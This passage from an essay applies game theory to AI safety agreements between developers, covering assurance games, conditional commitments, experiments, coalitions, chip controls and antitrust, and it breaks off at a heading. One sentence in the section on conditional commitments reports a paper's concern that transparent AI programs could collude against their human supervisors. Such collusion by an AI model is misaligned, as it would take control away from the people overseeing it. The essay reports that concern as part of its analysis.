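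*Coordination in an email game without “almost common knowledge”* (2003) shows that players can also coordinate if a mediator informs both at once, instead of one passing the news to the other, and messages fail rarely enough. How rarely depends on the payoffs. Suppose the regulator emails both developers and each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost. A developer that receives the message is 99 percent sure that the other did too, which is well above 80 percent.

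For the same reason, an evaluator can do more by publishing a report than by giving each company the same facts privately. Morris and Shin (2000) use this idea in *Global Games* to explain why financial markets react strongly when central bankers state the obvious. Traders learn little about the economy from such a statement, but they learn what other traders have heard. Similarly, if an evaluator published a finding that A had complied, B would know that A's managers expect B to have seen it.

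### How small doubts about payoffs spread

Developers are also unlikely to agree exactly on the size of the expected penalty. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied games in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error, which they called global games. Morris and Shin work through one of Carlsson and van Damme's examples, in which two players decide whether to invest. The running example with a regulator has the same structure.

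Suppose each developer estimates dF independently and is usually close but slightly wrong. A developer whose estimate is below 1 will breach regardless of what it expects its rival to do. A developer whose estimate is just above 1 will comply only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. Because there is a fair chance that the rival's estimate is below 1, this developer also breaches. That gives a developer with a slightly higher estimate reason to expect a breach, and the same reasoning repeats for successively higher estimates.

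This reasoning stops at an estimate of 1.5. A developer with that estimate needs to be 50 percent sure that its rival will comply, and the rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. The same reasoning works downward from estimates above 2, where a developer complies whatever its rival does. In the only equilibrium, each developer complies if its estimate is above 1.5 and breaches if it is below.

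Mutual compliance could be an equilibrium at an expected fine of 1.2 if every developer knew the penalty exactly, but not if their private estimates of it contain errors, however small. This holds as long as the penalty could be low enough to make breach dominant and could also be high enough to make compliance dominant. More generally, *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proved that in games with two players and two choices, the players must choose the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink toward zero.

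A regulator therefore has reason to aim for an expected fine above 1.5, not just above 1. Without a regulator, the argument rules out compliance when the estimated penalty is below 3, but it cannot rule out breach when it is above 3, because no penalty makes complying the best response to a breach.

Precise public information can restore both equilibria. If a statute fixed the fine and the regulator published reliable detection rates, the developers would have little private doubt about the penalty. They could then both comply at 1.2, but they could also both breach.

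### Five doubts that survive good checks

Suppose a regulator finds 90 percent of breaches and the fine is 2. The expected fine, dF, is then 1.8, and each developer needs to be only 20 percent sure that the other will comply. Developer A may still be unsure whether the regulator would miss a breach, whether B will choose to comply, whether B sees less risk than A does, whether the rule will last, and whether the regulator will act.

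Better verification mainly reduces the fear that a breach will go unnoticed. But B's behavior depends on what it believes the detection rate to be. If B thinks inspectors find only 60 percent of breaches, it expects a fine of 1.2 and will comply only if it is at least 80 percent sure that A will. A has to account for B's belief even if A knows that the inspectors are better than B thinks. Inspectors could address this by planting test violations and publishing how many they find.

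Even perfect records of B's past conduct don't settle whether B will comply in the future. Better detection lowers p*, so A needs less confidence that B will comply, but A will still breach if it puts that chance at 10 percent. With a regulator, A's doubt about B stops mattering once the expected fine is above 2. Without a regulator, it matters at any penalty, unless each developer can respond to the other's breach in time to avoid being left behind.

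Inspectors can check whether B ran its tests, but they can't check how dangerous B thinks racing is. If B thinks racing is safer than A does, B's payoffs might be T = 6 and P = 3. With an expected fine of 1.8, B would then do better by breaching whatever A does. Perfect detection would raise the expected fine only to 2, which would still give B no reason to comply. B would comply only if the fine were larger or if evidence of danger, perhaps from evaluations, changed its mind.

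Public statements are weak evidence of how much risk a leader sees. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It adds that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control in a speech, though the author is unsure what to make of that. These statements may well be sincere, but a leader who saw little risk would also benefit if they persuaded rivals to slow down.

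A new government may also repeal a rule before anyone is fined for breaking it. If a case takes 12 months and there is a 5 percent chance each month that a new government repeals the rule and drops open cases, the rule has about a 54 percent chance of surviving until the fine is due. The expected fine then falls from 1.8 to about 0.97, which puts the developers back in a prisoner's dilemma. Faster verification helps somewhat. If the case took three months, the expected fine would be about 1.54, and each developer would need to be about 46 percent sure that the other will comply.

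More verification helps least when developers doubt that the regulator will punish breaches. If they think there is only an even chance that it will impose a fine after finding a breach, the expected fine is 0.9. Perfect detection would raise it only to 1, and a developer would still need to be certain that its rival will comply. Penalties that take effect automatically, such as forfeited deposits, would help more.

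### Letting one developer respond to the other

A developer needs to trust its rival less if it can see what the rival has done before choosing for itself. Suppose a verifier proves that A has complied before B has to choose. B then complies too if dF is above 1. If A breaches, B also breaches. With a regulator, A therefore expects 4 from complying if B matches it, and 2 − dF from breaching.

A may still be unsure whether B is the kind of developer that would match its compliance. But going first is worthwhile if the chance that B would match is at least (2 − dF)/4, where dF is the expected fine. At an expected fine of 1.2, that is 20 percent, compared with the 80 percent A would need if both had to choose at once. Without a regulator, A needs a 50 percent chance at any penalty above 1. Neither figure applies in a prisoner's dilemma, because B would take advantage of A's compliance.

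The method works well for steps that are quick to prove and hard to reverse, such as handing a deposit to a third party or giving an evaluator access that the company cannot withdraw for a year. It works less well for a four-month testing program, because B could launch before A finished.

Fast checks can help even when both choose at once and there is no regulator. If a developer notices a breach in time and responds by racing too, each gets 2. When this happens with probability d, the threshold is

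p* = 2(1 − d)/(1 + d).

A detection probability of 0.5 gives a threshold of 67 percent, 0.8 gives 22 percent, and 0.9 gives about 11 percent.

### Small steps, public pledges and compensation

Developers can also build trust by dividing an agreement into stages. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B will comply, and a regulator's expected fine is 1.2. A would need that chance to be 80 percent to comply, so it breaches. If the developers instead split the game into ten equal stages, each with a tenth of the payoffs and fines, both can see the results of one stage before starting the next. In the first stage, A expects 0.24 from complying and 0.26 from breaching, so it gives up only 0.02 on average by trying compliance. If B complies, the other nine stages are worth 3.6 to A under mutual compliance, compared with 0.72 under mutual breach.

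A rival that intends to cheat could comply in the early stages to earn trust. The stages should therefore stay small, especially toward the end, so that the rival never gains much by cheating. A first stage might cover one data center or one minor model release.

Public pledges help if breaking them harms the company, because step 2 of Aumann's argument then no longer holds. Employees might resign, or customers might stop trusting the company's other claims. If this took another 0.5 off a company's payoff for every breach, p* would fall from 80 to 30 percent at an expected fine of 1.2. But the public may forgive a company that kept its pledge until a rival broke one. If the extra loss applied only to lone violators, p* would fall only to about 53 percent.

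Another remedy is to compensate a developer that complies while its rival breaches, which raises S. With a payment of K and a regulator, the threshold is

p* = (2 − dF − K)/(1 − K)

for payments that leave the top of this fraction above zero. At an expected fine of 1.2, a payment of 0.5 lowers p* from 80 to 60 percent. Any payment above 0.8 makes compliance the best choice whatever the rival does, so the fund would never have to pay. Someone still has to hold the money and decide whether there was a breach. A penalty is also necessary, because if the expected fine were below 1, a large payment would turn the game into Chicken and one developer would breach while the other collected compensation.

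### Commitments that depend on the other's commitment

Developers might not need to trust each other if each made its commitment depend on the other's. *Program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, shows how this could work even in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes two such programs. One, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the paper's running example, each player gets 4 if both submit CliqueBot. A player who switches to another program makes CliqueBot defect and gets at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch.

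CliqueBot won't cooperate with a program that does the same thing if their code differs by even a comma. DupocBot instead looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it can't find one within a set length. Two copies of DupocBot will both cooperate if that limit is large enough, because each can then find a proof, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

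Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching programs when both have submitted ones that always defect. But a player risks nothing by submitting CliqueBot. If the other player refuses to cooperate, the CliqueBot player still gets the 2 it would have had by defecting, rather than 0. Promises that take effect only when both developers make them have the same advantage.

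People already make conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of legal contracts, in which each side commits to honor the deal if the other does. It also mentions sellers that promise to match competitors' prices, which can make charging the monopoly price each seller's best strategy. Conditional commitments could support a cartel as well as a safety rule.

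Duclaux and colleagues write that company bylaws and government constitutions could serve as programs. A company might adopt a bylaw that delays each launch until it has finished its safety tests, as long as its rival has adopted the same bylaw. But they call full transparency a strong assumption, and also study programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They treat this as a danger because they are concerned with AI systems colluding against their human supervisors.

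A company is much harder to read than a program because its board can amend a bylaw, its managers can reinterpret one, and much of what matters happens in private conversations. A contract is more binding, but an agreement that needs a court to enforce it is not strictly self-enforcing. Conditional commitments are therefore most realistic for a few simple actions. For instance, two developers could give a third party control over the servers that release their models, with instructions to allow neither launch until both models have passed their tests. They could not do the same for the many small judgments that determine how carefully engineers train a model.

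## How people behave in these games in experiments

When mutual compliance and mutual breach are both equilibria, theory alone can't determine which one people will reach. Economists have studied this for decades with laboratory games, mostly played by students for small sums. Two studies from 2026 apply the method to an AI race.

### Whether promises help

In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) had pairs of people play a stag hunt. Each player got 1,000 points if both chose the stag, and a player who chose it alone got nothing. Choosing the rabbit always earned 800 points, so the stag was worth choosing only if a player was at least 80 percent sure the other would choose it too. In some games, one or both players could first announce their intended choice, but the announcement wasn't binding.

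These payoffs do not test Aumann's argument that a self-serving promise carries no information, because a player who plans to catch a rabbit gets 800 whatever the other does and so has no reason to lie. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) had payoffs that gave such a player a reason to lie. One version used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, under which even a player who planned to catch a rabbit wanted the other to go after the stag.

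Charness ran the games in Barcelona, mostly with undergraduates, who earned about $10 on average. They played ten rounds, each with a new, randomly drawn partner. One player marked an intended move on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose. Senders promised to choose stag in 95 percent of the stag hunts, and after such a promise both players chose it about 90 percent of the time.

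The table shows how often both players made the cooperative choice, whatever the message said. The figures for Cooper and colleagues come from the second half of their experiment.

| Game | No messages | One player sends a message | Both send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, Cooper and colleagues | 0 percent | 53 percent | 90 percent |
| Stag hunt, Charness | 13 to 21 percent | 86 percent | Not tested |
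| Prisoner's dilemma, Charness | Not tested | 2 percent | Not tested |

Charness varied the payoff for hunting stag alone, so the confidence a player needed that the other would also hunt stag ranged from about 67 to 88 percent. The results hardly changed. In the running example, a developer facing an expected fine of 1.2 needs 80 percent confidence, which is within that range.

In the prisoner's dilemma, 79 percent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did so, even though breaking the promise earned just 30 extra points, or about 20 cents, if the other player cooperated. In the stag hunts, senders who broke a promise lost 10 points, or about 7 cents, if the other player had believed it, and nearly everyone kept their promises. Whether people kept their promises therefore depended on whether doing so earned them more, even by a few cents. This fits the view that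 a penalty has to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, such as the stag hunt, before pledges can do much good.

In another version, senders had to choose their move before writing the message. Messages then helped much less, and play was not dramatically different from play without messages. This supports Joseph Farrell's view that a promise means more if it comes before the decision, although outsiders can rarely tell when a company decided.

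Promises also helped, but much less, in a study by Clark, Kay and Sefton, where both players could send messages in a game with the same incentive to lie. Charness reports from an early version of the study that players announced the stag 81 percent of the time but chose it only 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent when they could not communicate. Even after both had announced it, they chose it only half the time. In a repeat of the game that Cooper and colleagues used, where nobody gains by lying, players chose the stag 96 percent of the time after both had announced it.

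### Larger groups

All of these games had two players. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested larger groups, of 14 to 16 students. Each student chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A student's earnings rose with the lowest number anyone in the group had chosen and fell with the student's own number. Each student earned $1.30 in a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

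Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone does best when all choose 7. But in the large groups, the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Pairs that kept playing together usually reached 7. The students knew the payoffs. Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that they were uncertain only about what the others would choose.

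Small doubts about each player add up to a large doubt about a big group. Suppose every other player has a 95 percent chance of choosing 7, independently of the rest. Someone with one partner can be 95 percent sure that the partner will choose 7, but someone playing with 14 others can be only about 49 percent sure that all of them will. A safety rule has the same weakness if one careless developer can undo everyone else's restraint.

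### Groups that choose their own penalties

The experiments closest to adopting a checkable rule let people choose whether to be subject to penalties. *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) had participants choose between two groups in every round. In both groups, members could pay into a common fund that benefited all of them, but each member earned the most by letting the others pay. In one group, members could also spend money to punish or reward one another after seeing who had paid.

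Most participants avoided the group with punishment at first. By the end, nearly all had joined it and were contributing almost everything they had, while contributions in the other group had collapsed. Participants joined voluntarily, and no outside authority imposed the punishments.

Voting for a penalty may also help people trust each other. In *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions Are Non-deterrent*, Tyran and Feld (2006) studied fines too small to make contributing worthwhile for a selfish person. These fines did little when the experimenters imposed them, but compliance rose considerably when participants had voted for them. A vote in favor led people to expect others to contribute, and people who expected this were more likely to contribute themselves. If developers react similarly, an agreement they negotiate could reassure them more than an identical rule imposed by a government.

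Both experiments made cooperation easier than it would be in an AI race. Members could see exactly what each person had paid, so there was nothing to verify. In the first experiment, the two groups also had separate funds, so someone who stayed out gained nothing from the contributions of those who joined. A developer that stays out of a safety agreement, by contrast, can take customers from those that slow down.

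### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them. Each participant ran a company and in every round chose safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

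The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and the two split the prize if they tied. But a winner that had played unsafe could lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the pair, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. For example, with a maximum of 60 percent, a winner that had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

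The researchers registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected participants to play unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and each person's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data from 338 participants supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants played unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels.

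When the maximum risk was 10 percent, they did so 64 percent of the time. But the researchers added this version later, and 69 percent of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, sex, age and taste for risk, the differences between risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. Participants were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one regression, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance of unsafe play to about 70 percent. This is a correlation, but it fits what we would expect in an assurance game.

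Participants who were behind also tended to play unsafe more often than those who were ahead. The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the regressions, the effect appears mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen safe development, and it is statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions. Among participants who had just played unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were behind were slightly less likely to play unsafe again than those who were ahead.

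### What play at 60 percent shows

Fernández Domingos and Han analyze a simpler game in which each player must always play safe or always play unsafe. Both players playing safe and both playing unsafe are equilibria at 60 and at 90 percent. The next table gives the expected payoffs in points, how sure a player must be that its rival will always play safe before doing the same, and how often participants played unsafe.

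| Maximum risk | R | T | S | P | Confidence needed | Unsafe play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | No level is enough | 64 percent |
| 60 percent | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 68 percent | 56 percent |
| 90 percent | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3 percent | 56 percent |

At 60 percent, a pair that always played safe would earn more than twice as much as a pair that never did, yet participants chose unsafe development more than half the time. Taken alone, this result looks like the assurance problem. A player who was less than 68 percent sure that a rival would play safe did better by playing unsafe, and rivals played safe less than half the time, so distrust was reasonable.

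But participants behaved the same way at 90 percent, where the simpler game requires almost no trust, so distrust can't be the whole explanation. Some participants may have misjudged the risk. They could also play unsafe only occasionally, an option that the simpler game leaves out.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 60 percent and the rival always plays safe. A player who chooses unsafe development once wins by half a step and has only a 6.7 percent chance of losing everything. Its expected payoff rises from 59 to about 103. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, its expected payoff is about 99. The paper confirms that always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels when players can start with one unsafe move and then copy their rival.

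One breach was enough to win the whole prize, but the penalty grew with the number of breaches, so the penalty for a single breach was far too small at every level. The high rate of unsafe play is therefore weak evidence against rules whose penalties exceed the gain from even a small breach. It is better evidence that monitoring alone is not enough. Participants saw their rival's choice after every round, so a breach was certain to be detected one round later, but most choices were still unsafe.

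### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, tested seven language models in this race, each playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, unsafe play made up 17 percent of GPT-5-nano's choices, 22 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's and 33 percent of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human figure of 56 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

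Similar averages could come from different behavior. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people would do next, but it did little to predict what GPT-5.4-nano would do. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. That is close to the best play given the payoffs in the simpler game, and much closer than the human participants came.

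The models were also very sensitive to instructions. The researchers described a company's executive to five of the seven models, varying the executive's willingness to take risks across six levels. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. Among people, willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe play. A company that asked a model for advice could therefore get opposite answers depending on how it described its attitude to risk.

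It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of questions about how a move changes the state of the race and 17 percent of questions about expected payoffs.

*GT-HarmBench* gives some evidence from other games. On average, 15 models made the choice best for both sides combined in 57 percent of its stag hunt scenarios and 47 percent of its prisoner's dilemmas. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 98 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas but only 70 percent of the stag hunts, although a self-interested player has more reason to cooperate in a stag hunt. Its choices probably reflect a trained habit of cooperating, or the wording of the scenarios, more than a calculation of payoffs. Of the rule changes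 tested, adding mediation improved results the most.

These studies show how particular models respond to particular prompts. They would be direct evidence about AI companies only if companies let such models make their safety decisions. *Humans Are More Diverse* also cautions that its race leaves out regulation, communication, harm to others and much of how real AI laboratories work.

### From participants to companies

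The experiments with people also differ from the situation companies face. A student in one of them might lose a few dollars, and has no board, lawyers or investors to consider. Some of these differences would probably make companies more cooperative than the students, and others less.

Participants in the AI race experiment had two minutes for each decision, while a company can spend weeks on one. Its analysts would be more likely to notice that constant unsafe development is not worth a 90 percent chance of ruin. They would also be more likely to find a small breach that would benefit the company, so a badly designed penalty could fail more often with companies than with students.

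Companies also know who their rivals are and expect to deal with them for years. Charness's players kept their promises to strangers they could not identify, and a company with a reputation to protect has an additional reason to keep its word. But the chief executive who signs a pledge may leave, or may face investors who want the product launched, so rivals have to judge whether the whole organization will keep the promise.

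Larger stakes increase both the reward for winning and the harm from a disaster, so it is hard to say whether they would encourage or discourage cooperation. The percentages from these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often companies would comply. Comparisons within one experiment are more likely to apply to companies, such as the finding that the same kind of promise worked in a stag hunt and failed in a prisoner's dilemma.

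No published experiment appears to have varied verification in an AI race, although Fernández Domingos and Han list monitoring, transparency, commitment and liability among the changes that future work could test. Researchers could have pairs play the running example with expected fines of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and tell players about a rival's breach only if an inspection found it. At 1.5, where compliance depends on trust, they could see whether better inspections increase trust or only make breaches more expensive. To separate the two effects, they would raise the detection rate and lower the fine, keeping the expected fine the same.

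## More than two developers, and those who stay outside

A two-player game understates how much trust a safety agreement needs, because more than two companies develop frontier AI. Suppose there are six, and complying pays only if all the others comply. At an expected fine of 1.2, a developer in the running example has to be 80 percent sure of that. If its five rivals decide independently and each complies with probability q, the chance that all of them comply is q⁵. The developer therefore needs

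q ≥ 0.8^(1/5),

or about 96 percent confidence in every rival. If it is only 80 percent sure of each, the chance that all five comply is just 33 percent.

A larger penalty greatly reduces how confident the developer must be that its rivals will comply. At an expected fine of 1.8, it needs to be only 20 percent sure that all of them will, which requires about 72 percent confidence in each one.

The rivals' choices may also be linked. Suppose a regulator has an 85 percent chance of getting money for inspections. If it gets the money, each of the five rivals is 99 percent likely to comply, and otherwise none of them complies. Each rival is then only about 84 percent likely to comply overall, but there is an 81 percent chance that all five will, which is just enough.

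### When one breach does not spoil everything

Some agreements still work when one developer breaches them. If five of six developers report their security flaws to one another, the reports are still useful without the sixth. The next table keeps the 80 percent threshold and independent choices, but assumes a developer can benefit from complying even if some rivals breach.

| Rivals that must comply | Confidence needed in each |
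|---|---|
| All five | 96 percent |
| At least four | 83 percent |
| At least three | 67 percent |

A limit on dangerous training tolerates fewer breaches, since a single careless developer might cause a disaster that harms everyone. An agreement that can survive one breach also tempts each developer to be the one that breaches, as in the game of Chicken.

### Stable coalitions

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett studies this temptation among countries. All of them gain if they cooperate to protect the climate or the ozone layer, but each does even better by leaving the work to the others. Nobody can force a country to join a treaty, and members can withdraw, so a coalition is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

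Suppose each of six AI developers loses 5 by complying, and each one's compliance reduces a shared danger by an amount worth 2 to every developer, including itself. A developer that complies alone has a net loss of 3. If two comply, each has a net loss of 1, and if three comply, each has a net gain of 1, so a coalition needs at least three members to be worthwhile.

Three is also the largest stable size. If a member leaves a coalition of three, the other two stop cooperating, and the leaver's payoff falls from 1 to 0. But if a member leaves a coalition of four, the other three keep cooperating, and the leaver's payoff rises from 3 to 6. An outsider to a coalition of three stays out because joining would reduce its payoff from 6 to 3.

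The next table varies the benefit and keeps the cost at 5.

| Benefit to each developer when one complies | Stable coalition | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff | Payoff if all six comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 1.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.4 | None outside | 0.4 |

The stable coalition is smallest when full cooperation would be most valuable. If each developer's restraint is very valuable, a few members gain enough to continue the agreement without the rest, so a member loses little by leaving. If the gains are small, the agreement needs nearly every developer and collapses when a member leaves.

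In a race, outsiders also take customers from members. In the first row, if each outsider takes business worth 0.5 from each member, three members no longer break even and the coalition needs four. An inspection cost of 1.5 per member would have the same effect. Either change makes an agreement harder to start, but larger if it forms.

Patient developers might sustain a larger coalition by threatening to abandon the agreement if anyone leaves. But in the first row, if one of six members quit, the other five would each get 5 by keeping the agreement and nothing by abandoning it, so the threat is hard to believe.

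### What the Montreal Protocol did differently

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It set hard limits on production and consumption that tightened over time, and restricted trade, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Barrett thinks the protocol has lessons for climate agreements, which he thinks have failed to give countries the assurance they need.

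The protocol barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so those countries lost suppliers and customers. It also took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it, so a country could ratify early without having to cut its own use while most others did nothing.

In Hagen and Schneider's (2021) model, trade sanctions against outsiders who retaliate make membership more attractive in large coalitions and less attractive in small ones. In the example with a benefit of 2, joining costs an outsider a net 3. Suppose members and outsiders stop trading, and each broken trade link costs each side 0.8. An outsider facing five members loses 4 by staying out and can avoid that loss by joining, so it joins. An outsider facing two members loses only 1.6 by staying out, but would lose 2.4 in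 trade if it joined, because the three remaining outsiders would cut it off.

Members also have to be willing to impose the sanctions. In a simulation of fuel trade, Eichner and Pethig (2015) found that an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, and that the threat of one was not always credible. In some cases where the threat was not credible, payments among members made it so.

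The ozone problem was also easier in one respect, because manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals. A developer that gives up a more capable model may have nothing comparable to sell.

### Minimum coverage

An AI agreement could likewise take effect only once it reaches a set coverage, meaning the share of relevant frontier development that the rule binds and outsiders can credibly check. In the example with a benefit of 2, a clause requiring all six developers to take part would make full cooperation stable. A member that left would end the agreement, and its payoff would fall from 7 to 0. Without the clause, its payoff would rise to 10. The others might still waive the clause, since each would get 5 rather than 0 by continuing without the member that left. The clause is therefore stronger if waiving it requires a slow process, such as a new round of ratification.

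Such a clause protects a developer from being the only one to sign, but not from rivals that sign and then cheat, so the agreement still needs checks and penalties.

The effect of the threshold also depends on what it counts. Suppose it counts computing power used for frontier training, and the six developers have 30, 25, 20, 12, 8 and 5 percent of the total. If signatories must hold at least 90 percent, any of the four largest developers can block the agreement by refusing to sign. At 80 percent, only the two largest can. A lower threshold gives fewer developers a veto but lets more development stay outside the rule.

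### Access to markets and chips

Governments could allow only developers that accept the rule to sell in their markets or buy the most advanced chips. This would give outsiders a reason to join if they could not easily get the same chips elsewhere.

US policy on chip sales to China shows how hard this would be. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, although none had shipped as of May. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200, one of its advanced chips, to China. In November the department issued a rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers.

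Denying a developer chips encourages it to comply only if complying would restore its access. One bill that Lau and colleagues describe would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. A Chinese developer that accepted a safety rule would still get none of these chips, so the ban could slow it down but would not give it a reason to join. Conditional access would require Washington to supply chips to a rival once inspectors had confirmed its compliance.

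Chipmakers would also lose sales whenever a government cut off an outsider. The countries that gain most from the rule could help by compensating the country whose companies lose business, using payments like those in Eichner and Pethig's model.

### Sharing the winnings

A third device makes losing the race less bad for the losers. Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to give away a large share of any enormous future profits. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), Bova, Müller and Harack add this promise to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which enmity e measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster.

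Let τ be the share that the winner gives away, and let w measure how far donated profits fall short of profits the winner keeps. At w = 0.2, for example, a company values a donated dollar at 80 cents. The clause reduces the enmity that drives the race to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

If no company knows anyone's capability, all of them take every precaution when this number is at most μ/n, where n is the number of companies and μ is the highest possible capability. With e = 1, μ = 1 and w = 0.2, two companies have to pledge at least 56 percent of the winnings, and six at least 86 percent. With six companies, the clause raises each one's expected payoff from about 0.03 to about 0.71, because a disaster is very likely without it.

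In this design the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a company loses nothing by signing first, but one refusal blocks the scheme. Bova and his coauthors find that companies rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities. They acknowledge that enforcement is a harder problem, because the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings that would make it pay. Deposits made before the race ends would be easier to collect, though much smaller.

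### Laggards, leaders and open models

An outsider's effect on an agreement depends largely on how far behind the outsider is. One example is the six-month lag in Gan's model of a pause, though the real gap probably varies among companies.

A laggard gains from other developers' restraint. If the leaders slow to half speed and a laggard six months behind continues at full speed, it catches up in a year. The leaders can therefore tolerate the laggard for a while, but they have to bring it into the agreement before it reaches the frontier. One way is to apply the rule only above a certain level of capability. The laggard could then join without having to slow down yet. Its promise would still be untested when the rule began to apply, so members would need checks in place before then.

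A leader that is six months ahead could run the four months of tests in the report's opening example and still launch first. It therefore needs less assurance that others will comply, and is the natural one to comply first. But a rule that slows everyone equally also keeps the leader ahead, so laggards have reason to suspect the leader's motives. They might demand a share of its profits or access to its safety research in return for complying.

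Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run and modify the model, and the company cannot take the weights back. A penalty can deter publication but not undo it, so checks have to come before release. Published weights also limit how long other companies' caution is useful. If an open model with the same dangerous ability will appear in six months, withholding a closed model until then delays the danger, but withholding it longer adds little.

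An agreement can cover companies under another government only if that government enforces the rule at home. The government must therefore believe that it can join, and it has little reason to join an agreement meant to keep it behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Amodei's September 2026 essay calling for a slower pace also expressed a wish to widen the American lead over China. The state newspaper *China Daily* objected that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global."

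### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

Even a self-enforcing agreement may be unlawful. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves and judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harms. A joint pause could look like a restriction on output, one of the classic restraints the act was meant to prevent. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may be why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only each other's public models in 2025.

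The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research the more lenient review and limits damages to actual harm instead of three times that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* likewise concludes that current safe harbors offer only partial protection.

The size of the damages can decide whether developers join. Suppose customers could claim 1.5 in harm from each developer in the running example and had an even chance of winning. Triple damages would cost each developer 2.25 on average, more than the 2 it gains from moving from mutual breach to mutual compliance. Single damages would cost it 0.75, so the agreement would still be worthwhile.

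*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers filed a proposed class action in California in September. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly supported Amodei's proposal, and that this reduces the value of paid subscriptions. They also cite the July statement in which AI company employees described the pressure not to slow down alone. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

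These are allegations, and public support for a proposal is not necessarily an agreement. But the suit shows a conflict between assurance and antitrust law. In an assurance game, each developer needs to hear that its rivals will comply if it does. The clearer and more conditional these assurances are, the more they look like the terms of an agreement.

### What regulators said in 2026

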